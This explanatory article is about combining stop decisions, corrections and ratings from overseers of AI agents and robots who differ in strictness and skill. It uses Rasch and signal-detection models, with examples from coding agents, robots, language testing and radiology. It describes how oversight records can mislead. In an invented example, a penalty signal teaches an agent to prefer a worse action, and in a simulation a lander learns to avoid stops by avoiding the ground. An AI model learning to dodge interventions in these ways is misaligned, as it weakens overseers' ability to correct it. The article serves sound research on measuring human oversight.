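# Overseers with different intervention thresholds and how to pool their corrections

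## What overseers' corrections record and why pooling them is difficult

People often oversee AI systems by intervening. An overseer watches a robot, a car or a software agent at work and stops it, overrides it or marks down what it did. Some overseers are themselves AI models. An intervention is the overseer's decision to stop or override an action, and a correction is the action, if any, that the overseer puts in its place.

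Developers use overseers' decisions about whether to intervene both to train systems and to evaluate them. One overseer rarely supplies enough decisions, so developers combine those of several people into one training signal or score. This is difficult because overseers intervene at different points. For example, one driver grabs the wheel when a car drifts toward the lane marking, while another waits until the car has crossed it. The number of takeovers therefore depends on both how the car drives and when each driver chooses to step in, and the total alone doesn't separate the two.

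### Three kinds of record

In robotics and driving, the usual intervention is a takeover, in which the overseer seizes the controls, steers the machine out of trouble and hands control back. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for household robots in which touching a grip transfers control to the operator. At every timestep, the software stores the robot's sensor readings, the command the robot carried out, the command its policy (the learned function that chooses its actions) proposed, and a label for who had control. The label also marks the 15 frames before each takeover, about half a second. Without the proposed command, an analyst could see what the human did but not what the robot was about to do. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends that logs also keep the trigger of the takeover and the outcome.

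A log should name the overseer too. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated a robot that several scripted users correct in turn. They logged each correction, when it happened, who made it, and the robot's own action at that moment. Even when the log names each user, the users' contributions overlap. Suppose user A trains the robot to pass through the lower of two gaps in a wall before user B takes a turn. B is then correcting behaviour that A has shaped, and B's corrections depend partly on A's earlier ones. The overlap grows when users nudge the robot instead of taking over. If a nudge moves the action 30% of the way toward the user's choice, the recorded correction is still 70% the robot's own action.

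Takeover logs often lack the reason for the takeover, and they don't show exactly when it stopped being necessary. *AutoIntervene* (2026) points out that when control returns to the robot depends on the operator's judgement and button timing, so a recorded correction can continue into situations that the robot already handles.

The second kind of record comes from people who refuse or interrupt a step while using an AI agent on a computer. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from developers who had opted in to logging. The logs contain the user's prompts and the agent's replies, edits and commands. They also link each session to the code the developer finally saved and mark whether a human or the agent wrote each line, so an analyst can often see what replaced the agent's work. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's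 coding agent, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In 45.7% of turns, they objected after the agent had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. A language model sorted the prompts into these classes. An analyst who counted only interruptions would miss about nine in ten of the objections.

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each do 20 web-browsing tasks with an agent. They logged every action, who took it, when, and a snapshot of the page. Ten of the tasks were the same for everybody, which is rare in such data and makes it easier to compare people. Participants explained afterwards why they had stepped in. Some had caught a mistake, some had a preference they had never stated, and some were helping with a page the agent could not operate. So only some of the logged interventions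 were objections to something bad. The researchers sorted the participants into four styles, then left the "hands-off" group out of the data for their prediction model because it contained no interventions. That was reasonable for predicting interventions, but it would be a serious loss for measuring strictness, since the people who never step in may be the most lenient overseers in the sample.

Overseers who don't intervene may not have been looking, and agent records are especially weak on this point. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. Anthropic suspects that many users click through the prompts by reflex, though most of the commands are probably safe. A logged "yes" may therefore reflect a judgement or a habit. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode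 that skips the prompts, and a session without prompts contains no answers. A person's behaviour at the prompts also doesn't predict how readily they will interrupt the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent run without approving each step, yet interrupted it more often.

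Raters produce the third kind of record. They mark an output after the system has finished, so they don't stop the system and usually don't replace the output. They intervene only by giving a low mark. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed 6,312 ratings of news summaries from a dataset released by OpenAI. Fifteen trained raters had scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. Each entry identifies the rater and the model or other source that produced the summary, which is more than many rating datasets offer, but many summaries had only one rater. Where two people had scored the same summary, their agreement was poor to moderate. Three of the fifteen raters were fairly consistently harsher than the rest, and three others were more generous.

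### How developers use the records

One use of corrections is imitation, in which the developer trains the system to copy each correction as an example of what to do in that situation. Ai and colleagues add the frames in which the operator had control to the training data, retrain the robot and deploy it to collect more. After four rounds, its average success rate across eight tasks rose from 25.6% to 93.9%, so human corrections can be very good training data. However, a strict overseer takes over more often than a lenient one and so tends to supply more of the examples.

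Another approach is to ignore the correction and penalise whatever the overseer stopped. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) give a score of −1 to the step at which the overseer pressed an emergency stop and 0 to every other step, and the system learns to keep its total high. The overseer need not be good at the task, an advantage that *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes of an earlier method of this type. But a stop marks a behaviour as unacceptable without specifying a better one. In a simulation by Pronovost and colleagues, the overseer stopped a lander when it descended too quickly near the ground. A lander trained only to avoid stops stayed away from the ground altogether.

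Developers also compare versions of a system by how often people intervened or by the average rating they gave. In the household-robot experiments, the time under human control per episode fell by 72% over four rounds, and a separate test without human help confirmed that the robots had improved. The separate test is important because the number of interventions will also fall if a lenient overseer replaces a strict one, and *Physical AI* warns that fewer interventions do not imply improvement if failures increase.

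The size of such differences between people is hard to judge from a log. Ai and colleagues had three operators supervise a robot that hung mugs on a rack. In the first round, the operators had control for 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4% of the time. These figures don't establish that the second operator was twice as strict, because the share of time depends on how long a repair takes as well as on how readily a person starts one, and the operators differed in experience.

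The consequences are easier to see with ratings. In the OpenAI data, summaries by a model called T5 had the highest raw average rating. After Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish adjusted for how each rater used the scale, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of T5. The original ranking clearly depended on who had done the rating, but confirming the new one would require an independent measure of quality.

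### Ana, Ben and Cara

In an invented example, three people oversee the same AI agent. Ana is strict, Ben is in the middle and Cara is lenient. They agree on which actions are worse than others, and differ only in how bad an action must be before they step in.

The agent sometimes does something mildly objectionable (Y), such as rewording a sentence that nobody asked it to touch. It sometimes does something worse (X), such as overwriting a colleague's notes. Ana and Cara work different shifts, and as a result only Ana ever sees Y and only Cara ever sees X.

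| | Ana (strict) | Ben (middle) | Cara (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action Y (mild) | stops it 73 times in 100 | never sees it | never sees it |
| Action X (worse) | never sees it | never sees it | stops it 27 times in 100 |

A developer who pools these decisions finds that overseers stop Y 73% of the time and X 27% of the time, and wrongly concludes that Y is the worse action. This error affects each use of the record. If the developer penalises stops with −1, Y receives an average reward of −0.73 and X an average of −0.27, so the agent learns to prefer X. If the developer trains on corrections, a hundred instances of each action yield 73 corrections against Y and 27 against X. If the developer evaluates agents by how often they are stopped, a version that often does Y will score worse than one that often does X.

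Collecting more of the same data, even ten thousand sightings of each action, would make the two percentages more precise but leave the order just as wrong. Adding the overseers' names is necessary but not enough, because Ana and Cara have never judged the same action and the record doesn't show which of them is stricter. The figures fit the true explanation, that Ana is strict and Y is mild, but they fit equally well if the two women are equally strict and Y is the worse action. Decisions by Ben on both actions would help distinguish these explanations, since he would stop X more often than Y.

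Real records contain the same ambiguity. Baumann and colleagues found that developers kept 65.0% of the agent's code in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code they saved, compared with 55.9% in sessions where the developer and agent wrote the code together. They note that the higher figure may reflect better code or less scrutiny.

### Badness, threshold and log-odds

The badness of an action is how objectionable it is, on a scale that the overseers are assumed to share. Nobody observes badness directly, so an analyst has to infer it from which overseers stopped which actions. An overseer's intervention threshold is the badness at which that person steps in half the time. Stricter overseers have lower thresholds. The definition uses "half the time" because people are not perfectly consistent, and the same person may stop an action one day and allow it another.

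Ana stops Y more than half the time, so Y lies above Ana's threshold. Cara stops X less than half the time, so X lies below Cara's. The developer wanted to compare X with Y, but each percentage only places an action relative to the threshold of the one person who watched it.

Badness and thresholds are both measured in log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. For Ana and Y the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, and for Cara and X they are 27 to 73, or about 0.37. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is about +1 for Ana and Y, about −1 for Cara and X, and exactly 0 for an even chance. A one-unit step in log-odds changes the percentage less near 0% and 100% than near 50%. One unit raises 50% to 73%, a second raises it to 88%, and a third raises it to 95%.

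Some interventions do not fit the assumption of a shared scale. In Pathak and Krishna's study, one simulated user wants the robot to take the low gap and another wants it to take the high one. Neither user is stricter than the other, because they disagree about which action is bad.

### When to stop and what to do instead

Ana, Ben and Cara have so far only decided whether to stop the agent. An overseer who takes over also decides what the system should have done instead. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) models the two decisions separately, and its data suggest that people can be useful in deciding whether to intervene but unreliable in deciding what to do instead. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, which gave about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers judged those steps with a reference policy that they had trained to do the tasks well.

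People tended to step in after the robot had made little progress for a while. The quality of its latest move hardly predicted whether they would step in. The action under way when a person takes over is therefore not necessarily the one they objected to, so a method that penalises only that action may penalise the wrong one.

The corrections themselves were often poor, so an overseer may be right that something has gone wrong and still correct it badly. By the reference policy's estimate, the actions people chose during takeovers implied a route to the goal about 3.2 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary human demonstrations. About 30% of the takeover segments left the robot further from success than before. These estimates depend on how accurate the reference policy is, and eight people in a simulator are a small sample, but the gap between takeovers and demonstrations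 is wide.

The two questions also call for different kinds of pooling. Under the shared-scale assumption, an analyst can place decisions about when to stop on one scale from mild to bad, then adjust for each person's threshold. Corrections can't be placed on such a scale, and averaging them can fail. If one user steers the robot toward the low gap and another toward the high gap, the average of their corrections would steer it toward the wall between them.

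Strictness does affect corrections in one way, by changing where they begin. Ana takes over early, when a small adjustment is enough. Cara waits longer, so her corrections start from worse situations, and a system trained only on Ana's corrections would see few examples of how to recover from those.

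## The intervention threshold as a measure of strictness

Ana steps in early and Cara steps in late, and one formula can express how far apart they are. The chance that overseer j stops action i is

P(stop) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(bᵢ − tⱼ)))

Here bᵢ is the badness of the action, tⱼ is the overseer's threshold, and a is the slope, which sets how steeply the chance of a stop rises with badness. When badness equals the threshold, exp(0) is 1 and the chance is one half, which matches the definition of the threshold. Real overseers also differ in slope, but this reflects skill rather than strictness. With a = 1 for everyone, the log-odds of a stop are bᵢ − tⱼ.

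Suppose Ana's threshold is −1, Ben's is 0 and Cara's is 2. For an action with b = 0, Ana's chance of stopping it is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 1 / 1.37, or 73%. The same formula gives the other figures.

| Chance of stopping | Ana (t = −1) | Ben (t = 0) | Cara (t = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action Y (b = 0) | 73% | 50% | 12% |
| Action X (b = 1) | 88% | 73% | 27% |

Each overseer stops X more often than Y, but the developer's log contained only the 73% at the top left and the 27% at the bottom right. If all three had watched both actions equally often, the pooled record would have shown the right order, with X stopped 63% of the time and Y 45%.

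The formula also pins down what the developer was missing. Ana's 73% means that Y lies 1 unit above Ana's threshold, and Cara's 27% means that X lies 1 unit below Cara's. Subtracting one from the other gives

b(X) − b(Y) = t(Cara) − t(Ana) − 2

So X is the worse action only if Cara's threshold is more than 2 units above Ana's. The true gap is 3, which makes X worse by 1.

Thresholds have no natural zero. Adding 5 to every badness and every threshold leaves all the percentages unchanged, so analysts choose a zero, often the average overseer's threshold. An overseer is therefore strict or lenient only relative to others on the same scale, and analysts can't tell from the model whether the whole group is too lenient.

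A given gap between two overseers' thresholds corresponds to a fixed ratio between their odds of stopping an action. Ana's odds are exp(3), or about 20, times Cara's for every action. The difference in percentage points varies with the action. It is 61 points for both X and Y, but only 11 for a very bad action with b = 4, which Ana stops 99% of the time and Cara 88%.

### What the overseer is reacting to

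The S-shaped curve can arise if overseers have a sharp cut-off but perceive badness with random error. If the errors follow a logistic distribution, the result is the formula above, while normally distributed errors give the probit model, which has nearly the same shape.

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) uses a probit model of when people supervising a robot intervene. A person compares the action they would take with the one they expect from the robot, and tends to intervene when their own is better by more than a constant, c. The person has to decide before seeing the robot's next move, so the badness in this model is a forecast. Someone who trusts the robot too much will therefore rarely intervene, even with a low threshold.

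The constant c is the effort of stepping in. Including it in the threshold formula would give b − t − c, but intervention data alone reveal only the sum t + c, so a strict overseer with an awkward stop button can produce the same record as a lenient overseer with a convenient one.

The "action" in the formula may also have to be a stretch of behaviour. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that participants tended to take over when a simulated robot stopped making progress, and they built a threshold model from this finding. The model gives one probability of intervening when progress over the last k steps falls below a cut-off, and another otherwise. When they used the model in place of real people to compare six learning algorithms, the ranking matched the one from human evaluations. This small test suggests that b should sometimes describe the last several seconds rather than the latest move.

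### From yes-or-no decisions to graded marks

With a = 1, the threshold formula has the same form as a model for school tests that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* explains that in Rasch's model, the log-odds that a person answers a question correctly equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. In the threshold formula, badness replaces ability and the threshold replaces difficulty.

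Raters usually give grades, so the model needs an extension. Suppose overseers mark each action 0 (acceptable), 1 (minor fault) or 2 (serious fault). If a mark is either 1 or 2, choosing between them is again a yes-or-no decision, and the same holds for 0 and 1. The formula therefore applies to each step between neighbouring marks, with an extra term τₖ for the height of the step up to mark k:

log-odds of mark k rather than k − 1 = b − t − τₖ

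Suppose the first step has height −1 and the second +1. For action X, Ana's log-odds are 3 for the first step and 1 for the second. Mark 0 has a weight of 1, and each higher mark's weight is the previous weight multiplied by the odds at that step. The weights for marks 0, 1 and 2 are then 1, 20.1 and 54.6, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 1%, 27% and 72%. Cara's log-odds are 0 and −2, and the same calculation gives 47%, 47% and 6%. So the same action receives an average mark of 1.7 from Ana and 0.6 from Cara.

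Many rating schemes also have several criteria, such as accuracy and coherence, and good marks may be harder to get on one than on another. Adding a term for the criterion completes the many-facet Rasch model. Its usual form is for marks that rise with quality:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

- Pₖ is the chance that the rater gives mark k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the chance of the mark just below it.
- θ is the quality of the work.
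- δ is the difficulty of the criterion.
- ρ is the severity of the rater.
- τₖ is the height of the step from mark k − 1 to mark k.

A "facet" is anything that affects the mark, such as the work, the criterion or the rater. All the terms are in log-odds, so a rater who is one unit more severe lowers the expected mark as much as a one-unit drop in the work's quality would.

*Many-faceted Rasch measurement* (Linacre, 1989), a doctoral thesis at the University of Chicago, gave the first full statement of the model. A year later, *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring* (Linacre, Wright and Lunz, 1990) applied it to an exam for laboratory technicians in which 15 judges rated 287 candidates, with each candidate's work going to three of the judges. One candidate scored 25 points out of 45 and another 33, but their estimated abilities, adjusted for the judges they had drawn, were 0.43 and 0.41. The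 standard error on the first estimate was 0.27, so the two candidates were practically level. A pass mark of 30 on the raw scores would have failed the first candidate and passed the second.

### What the model assumes

The basic model gives each rater one severity for all cases and times, so it cannot represent a rater who is harsh only about grammar or who grows more lenient during the afternoon. It also gives every rater the same slope.

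Using the intervention threshold as a measure of strictness assumes that all overseers are judging the same quality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tested this assumption on their summary ratings and found that scores on the four criteria were correlated closely enough to treat quality as one thing. They add that four criteria are too few for a firm conclusion.

The ratings must also be independent of each other once the model has accounted for quality, criterion and rater. Raters who confer break this assumption because their marks agree more than the model predicts. An analyst of takeover logs would also break it by counting every timestep as a separate decision. A takeover that lasts 200 timesteps reflects one decision to step in, and counting it as 200 would make the estimate of the overseer's threshold look far more certain than it is.

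The simplest version also assumes that all raters use the steps of the scale in the same way. When Linacre and colleagues analysed their data under this assumption, judge B was 0.35 units more severe than judge G. When they instead estimated step heights for each judge, B and G were equally severe. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also estimated steps for each rater, which helps to distinguish severity from a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. Many marks in their data were sevens, the highest possible, so a rater who preferred the middle could easily have looked harsh.

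### How far trained examiners differ

Language testing has some of the best evidence on the size of these differences. TestDaF is a German-language exam for foreign applicants to German universities, and its raters are experienced teachers who are selected, trained and regularly monitored. *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (Eckes, 2005) fitted the many-facet model to one worldwide sitting with more than 1,300 candidates, in which two raters independently marked each performance.

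The 29 writing raters differed in severity by up to 4.26 units of log-odds, about a third of the spread among the candidates. For a given essay and criterion, the most lenient rater's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring marks were about 70 times those of the most severe. The 31 speaking raters differed by up to 2.85 units. The invented gap of 3 units between Ana and Cara is therefore realistic.

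Adjusting for these differences in severity would have moved 13.5% of candidates by one level in writing and 17.1% in speaking. The adjustment reversed the order of one pair of candidates. One, scored by two very lenient raters, fell from a raw average of 4.50 to an adjusted score of 4.03. The other, scored by the most severe rater in the group, rose from 4.33 to 4.65.

Thomas Eckes found a similar spread in an earlier TestDaF sitting, analysed in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009). The 18 raters spread over 4.64 units, or 1.23 points on a scale from 2 to 5. The difference is visible even without a model. Two of the raters marked the same 21 essays and disagreed on 16, and the same rater gave the higher mark each time. They ranked the essays fairly similarly but had different standards.

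High agreement can also be misleading. Another pair in that sitting gave identical marks to 12 of 20 essays, one of the best rates in the group, but the analysis showed that they were the two most severe raters. A developer who keeps only the overseers who agree with each other may end up with a panel that is uniformly strict.

The 15 judges of laboratory technicians varied less, with a range of only 0.86 units. These ranges are only roughly comparable, because a range depends on the two most extreme members of a group and tends to grow with the group's size. The unit also depends on how consistent the raters are. If they become less erratic while their standards stay the same, the gaps between them in log-odds grow. Still, even the smallest of these ranges was enough to erase an eight-point difference between two candidates.

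Raters in each of these groups still differed in severity after training, so the usual advice in the field is to train raters to be consistent and then correct for those differences. *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity* argues for correcting the scores because training does not easily change how judges perceive a performance.

### "Severe" can mean strict or lenient

Readers comparing papers need to check which way each severity scale runs. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call raters severe when they give lower scores for quality. Such raters object readily, so they are strict.

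Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use "severity" for the opposite tendency. They fitted the many-facet model to ratings of social media comments, where higher marks mean more hateful comments. Like Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, they subtract severity from the log-odds, but here the subtraction makes a high mark for hatefulness less likely. Their severe rater is slow to flag hate speech, and so is lenient in the sense of having a high intervention threshold. The term still makes sense because such a rater is strict about what counts as hateful.

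All nine AI models in the main comparison had lower severity than the median human rater, meaning that they flagged comments more readily. Reading "lower severity" as leniency would reverse this result. In a wider set of 33 models, those with higher scores on a general index of capability tended to have higher severity, meaning that they were slower to flag.

Some models add the rater term instead of subtracting it. *Rater Effects and Double Scoring in IRT Proficiency Estimation* (Song, LeBeau and Lee, 2021) uses one in which a positive value means that the rater gives higher scores than the work deserves. The term is measured in points on the marking scale, not in log-odds.

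| Source | High marks mean | A high rater value means | Relation to the threshold t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish | good work | strict | opposite sign |
| Sachdeva and Boudol | hateful comment | lenient | same sign |
| Song and colleagues | good work | lenient | same sign, different unit |

To tell whether a high rater term means a strict or a lenient rater, an analyst needs to know what a high mark means and whether the model adds or subtracts the term. Getting this backwards would make an adjustment double the differences between raters instead of removing them.

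### Why a low intervention rate is not evidence of leniency

Suppose Ana supervises a careful agent whose actions all have a badness of −3, and Cara supervises a careless one whose actions all have a badness of 3. Ana will stop 12% of the actions and Cara 73%, although Ana is much stricter.

The same thing happened in the TestDaF sitting with 18 raters. One rater gave an average mark of 3.48 and another 3.58, so the first looked slightly stricter. But the first had received weaker essays, and the analysis in the Council of Europe chapter found that rater more lenient than the second by more than 2 units.

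The threshold of an overseer who never intervenes is harder to estimate, because no finite value fits best. Raising the threshold always makes a record with no interventions slightly more likely, so the best estimate is infinite. For an overseer who stops everything, the best estimate is minus infinity.

Software can still give a finite estimate by adjusting the score. According to Winsteps' *Xtreme (extreme score adjustment)*, the Facets program treats a total of zero as if it were 0.3. For an overseer who watched ten actions with b = 0 and stopped none, that gives a threshold of about 3.5. An adjustment of 0.5, which is also in use, would give 2.9 from the same data. *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores* (Wright, 1998) explains that such adjustments rest on a prior belief that the test suited the person, so that a score of zero puts them only just off the scale. That belief is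 reasonable for a student who sat a suitable exam, but much less so for an overseer who may have seen nothing worth stopping.

If an overseer has let every action pass, it is more accurate to report a lower bound on their threshold than a single number. If they let ten actions with b = 0 pass, any threshold below about 1 would have made that record less than 5% likely. After a hundred such actions, the bound rises to about 3.5. Cara would let all ten pass 28% of the time, so the shorter record isn't enough to distinguish her from someone who would never stop anything. If the ten actions had a badness of −3, even Ana would let them all pass 28% of the time, and the record would be almost no use for measuring strictness.

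An overseer who stops everything may be extremely strict, or may have been watching a terrible agent. Cara, for example, would have a 62% chance of stopping all ten actions if each had badness 5. The overseer may also press the button regardless of what the agent does, in which case there is no threshold to estimate. Records with no variation also do not help order the actions, because the overseer treated them all alike.

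An overseer who isn't always watching can also look lenient. Suppose Ana watches only a fifth of the time, at random, and the log counts every unwatched action as one that Ana allowed. Ana will appear to stop Y about 15% of the time, close to Cara's 12%. The two differ clearly only on very bad actions. At b = 6, Cara stops 98%, while Ana's apparent rate can't rise above 20% because Ana misses the other 80%.

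The remedy is to treat unwatched actions as missing. The many-facet model allows this because it estimates each term only from the judgements that people made and, according to Winsteps, does not require analysts to fill in the gaps. For this to work, the log must record whether the overseer was watching.

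## Strictness and skill

Ana, Ben and Cara have all had a slope of 1 so far, so they differ in strictness but not in skill. Ben, whose threshold is 0, stops 73% of actions with a badness of 1 and 27% of those with a badness of −1. An overseer with the same threshold but a slope of 3 stops 95% and 5%. Greater strictness raises both percentages, while greater skill raises the percentage for the worse actions and lowers it for the milder ones.

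A slope estimated only from overseers' decisions can mislead, because the badness scale comes from the same decisions. Overseers who share a blind spot will agree with each other and look skilled. To learn whether they are right, an analyst needs outside evidence about which actions were harmful.

### Hits and false alarms

An analyst can apply signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, to an overseer's decisions. Stopping a harmful action is a hit, letting one pass is a miss, and stopping a harmless action is a false alarm. The theory assumes that each action gives the overseer some amount of evidence of harm, and that the overseer stops the action if the evidence exceeds a cut-off. Harmful actions usually give more evidence than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, so no cut-off avoids both misses and false alarms.

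Two numbers describe the overseer. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from harmful actions and the average from harmless ones, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means that the overseer stops actions on weaker evidence. If H is the share of harmful actions that the overseer stops and F is the share of harmless ones, then

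d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. An overseer who stops 84% of harmful actions and 16% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models act, pairs d′ with the slope of the response curve and c with the point where the curve crosses one half. The slope and crossing point correspond to a and t in the threshold formula.

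Perfect scores cause the same problem for d′ as they do for thresholds. An overseer who catches five out of five harmful actions has an infinite d′. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which adds one half to the hits and one to the number of harmful actions. The hit rate becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

An overseer's sensitivity (d′) depends partly on working conditions, so a low d′ may be the result of a bad screen rather than a lack of skill. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as signal detection and lists poor interfaces and too little viewing time among the things that keep people from noticing a problem.

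Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, depends on both sensitivity and criterion. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) asked five language models to check an assistant's restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements, and varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its work. When the models couldn't tell which restaurant each customer review described, their accuracy fell from 80% with no such account to 70% with a detailed one. They still rejected practically every bad recommendation, but the share of good ones they rejected rose from 39% to 60%. Their criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.59 while their sensitivity (d′) went from 2.42 to 2.66, so they had become stricter without becoming worse at spotting errors. The experiment could show little about how the accounts affect the detection of subtler errors, because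 the evidence against each bad recommendation was always in view and the hit rate was close to 100%.

### If only thresholds differ, more stops mean fewer misses

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each watch 1,000 similar actions, of which 100 are harmful. All three have a d′ of 2. A fourth overseer, Dan, has a d′ of 1.

| | d′ | c | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions stopped | All stops |
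|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | −0.25 | 89 | 11 | 204 | 293 |
| Ben | 2 | 0.25 | 77 | 23 | 95 | 172 |
| Cara | 2 | 0.75 | 60 | 40 | 36 | 96 |
| Dan | 1 | 0 | 69 | 31 | 278 | 347 |

Stops go up and misses go down from Cara to Ben to Ana. This has to happen when overseers differ only in their thresholds, because a stricter overseer stops everything a more lenient one would, and more. The extra stops can't create new misses, and each can prevent at most one. The difference in misses divided by the difference in stops must therefore lie between −1 and 0. For Ana and Cara, it is −29/197, or about −0.15.

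Dan stops 54 more actions than Ana and still misses 20 more harmful ones, which gives a ratio of about +0.4. A difference in thresholds alone can't produce a positive ratio, so Dan must be worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. He makes more stops because so many harmless actions look bad to him. By the criterion c, he is no stricter than Ana.

The test can rule out equal skill but can't confirm it. For example, Cara's d′ is twice Dan's, but Dan stops far more actions and misses fewer, so the ratio for that pair is −9/251, well inside the permitted range.

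### Why a less skilled overseer may be right to stop more

Where an overseer should draw the line depends on what each error costs. Suppose a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, and an overseer believes that an action has a chance p of doing harm. The expected cost of letting it pass is 9p, and the expected cost of stopping it is 1 − p. Stopping is cheaper when

9p > 1 − p

which is true whenever p is above 10%. In general, if a miss costs r times as much as a false alarm, the overseer should stop any action whose chance of harm exceeds 1 / (1 + r).

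Two overseers who both follow the 10% rule can still stop very different numbers of actions. If 15% of all actions are harmful, an overseer who can perfectly tell harmful actions from harmless ones will stop exactly that 15%. An overseer who can't tell them apart at all should stop everything, because every action has a 15% chance of being harmful. Both are behaving sensibly, and they agree on how bad it is to allow a harmful action or stop a harmless one.

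The less extreme case of Dan works in the same way. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the best cut-off in terms of the evidence. If correct decisions carry no extra reward, an overseer should stop an action when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a harmful action as from a harmless one, where

β* = (odds that an action is harmless) / r

In the table, the odds that an action is harmless are 900 to 100, or 9. With r = 9, β* is 1 and the best criterion is 0, which is the one Dan uses. Dan is therefore already doing as well as his skill allows, and he makes 347 stops. An overseer with the same criterion and a d′ of 2 would make 227.

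Low skill can also be a reason to intervene less. If only 5% of actions are harmful, an overseer who can't tell them apart should never stop anything, since each action's chance of harm is below the 10% threshold. Less skilled overseers therefore have reason to be stricter mainly when missing a harmful action is bad enough to outweigh the rarity of harm.

A small medical study fits this reasoning. In *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound*, six examiners judged whether salivary gland growths were malignant. The two with the lowest d′, 0.97 and 0.83, were also the only two whose criterion leaned toward calling a growth malignant. With so few examiners, this could be a coincidence, and the pattern doesn't show whether they leaned that way because they knew they were unsure.

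The cost rule can also show whether extra strictness is worthwhile. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the detailed accounts prevented about 7 misses and added about 105 false alarms per 1,000 recommendations, assuming half the recommendations are bad. This is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Radiologists who diagnose more also miss more

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, applied the test of equal skill to radiologists. They analysed 4,663,840 of the roughly 5.5 million chest X-rays that emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration ordered between 1999 and 2015. The sample covered 3,199 radiologists. They counted a diagnosis if the patient's record showed pneumonia around the time of the X-ray, and a miss if the patient left without a diagnosis but received one at a visit within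 the next 10 days.

Comparing radiologists is only fair if they see similar patients. Hospitals usually gave an X-ray to whichever radiologist was on call, so among patients who arrived at the same place and kind of time, the choice should be close to random. Chan and colleagues checked this with 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders. These strongly predicted whether a patient would receive a diagnosis, but barely predicted whether the patient's radiologist diagnosed pneumonia often. Because a slight imbalance remained, the researchers repeated the analysis using only 44 of the 104 hospital groups, in which patients' ages were evenly spread across radiologists.

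Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of miss rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a missed case from 0.2% to 1.8%.

Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, whereas they would have missed fewer if they had differed only in their thresholds. For each additional percentage point in a radiologist's diagnosis rate, the miss rate was 0.29 points higher, or 0.34 in the 44 better-balanced hospital groups. Equal skill would require a figure between −1 and 0. Chan and colleagues also tried all 1,024 combinations of ten sets of patient characteristics as controls, and the result never came close to zero. Equal skill would imply that diagnosing pneumonia, which usually leads to antibiotics,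 makes patients more likely to come back with untreated pneumonia.

This part of the study needs few assumptions beyond near-random assignment. Measuring how much skill matters required a fuller model, in which each radiologist sees a noisy signal of the patient's true condition and diagnoses pneumonia if the signal exceeds a cut-off. Skill is the correlation between the signal and the true condition. It averaged 0.85 across radiologists, with 0.76 at the 10th percentile and 0.93 at the 90th.

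Each radiologist in the model also judges how many times worse a miss is than an unnecessary diagnosis. The average ratio was 6.71, which by the cost rule means treating anyone whose chance of pneumonia is above about 13%. The 10th and 90th percentiles were 5.60 and 7.91, or cut-offs of about 15% and 11%. So the radiologists broadly agreed on this ratio, and many of those who diagnosed pneumonia most often were compensating for being worse at detecting it.

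Chan and colleagues then simulated giving every radiologist average skill while letting each keep their own view of how bad each kind of error is. The variation in diagnosis rates fell by 39% and the variation in miss rates by 78%. When they gave everyone the same view of the errors and left skill unchanged, the variation in diagnosis rates fell by 29% and the variation in miss rates hardly changed. The percentages need not add up to 100 because the two simulations are separate. The results suggest that a radiologist's miss rate depends mostly on skill, while the diagnosis rate depends on both skill and strictness.

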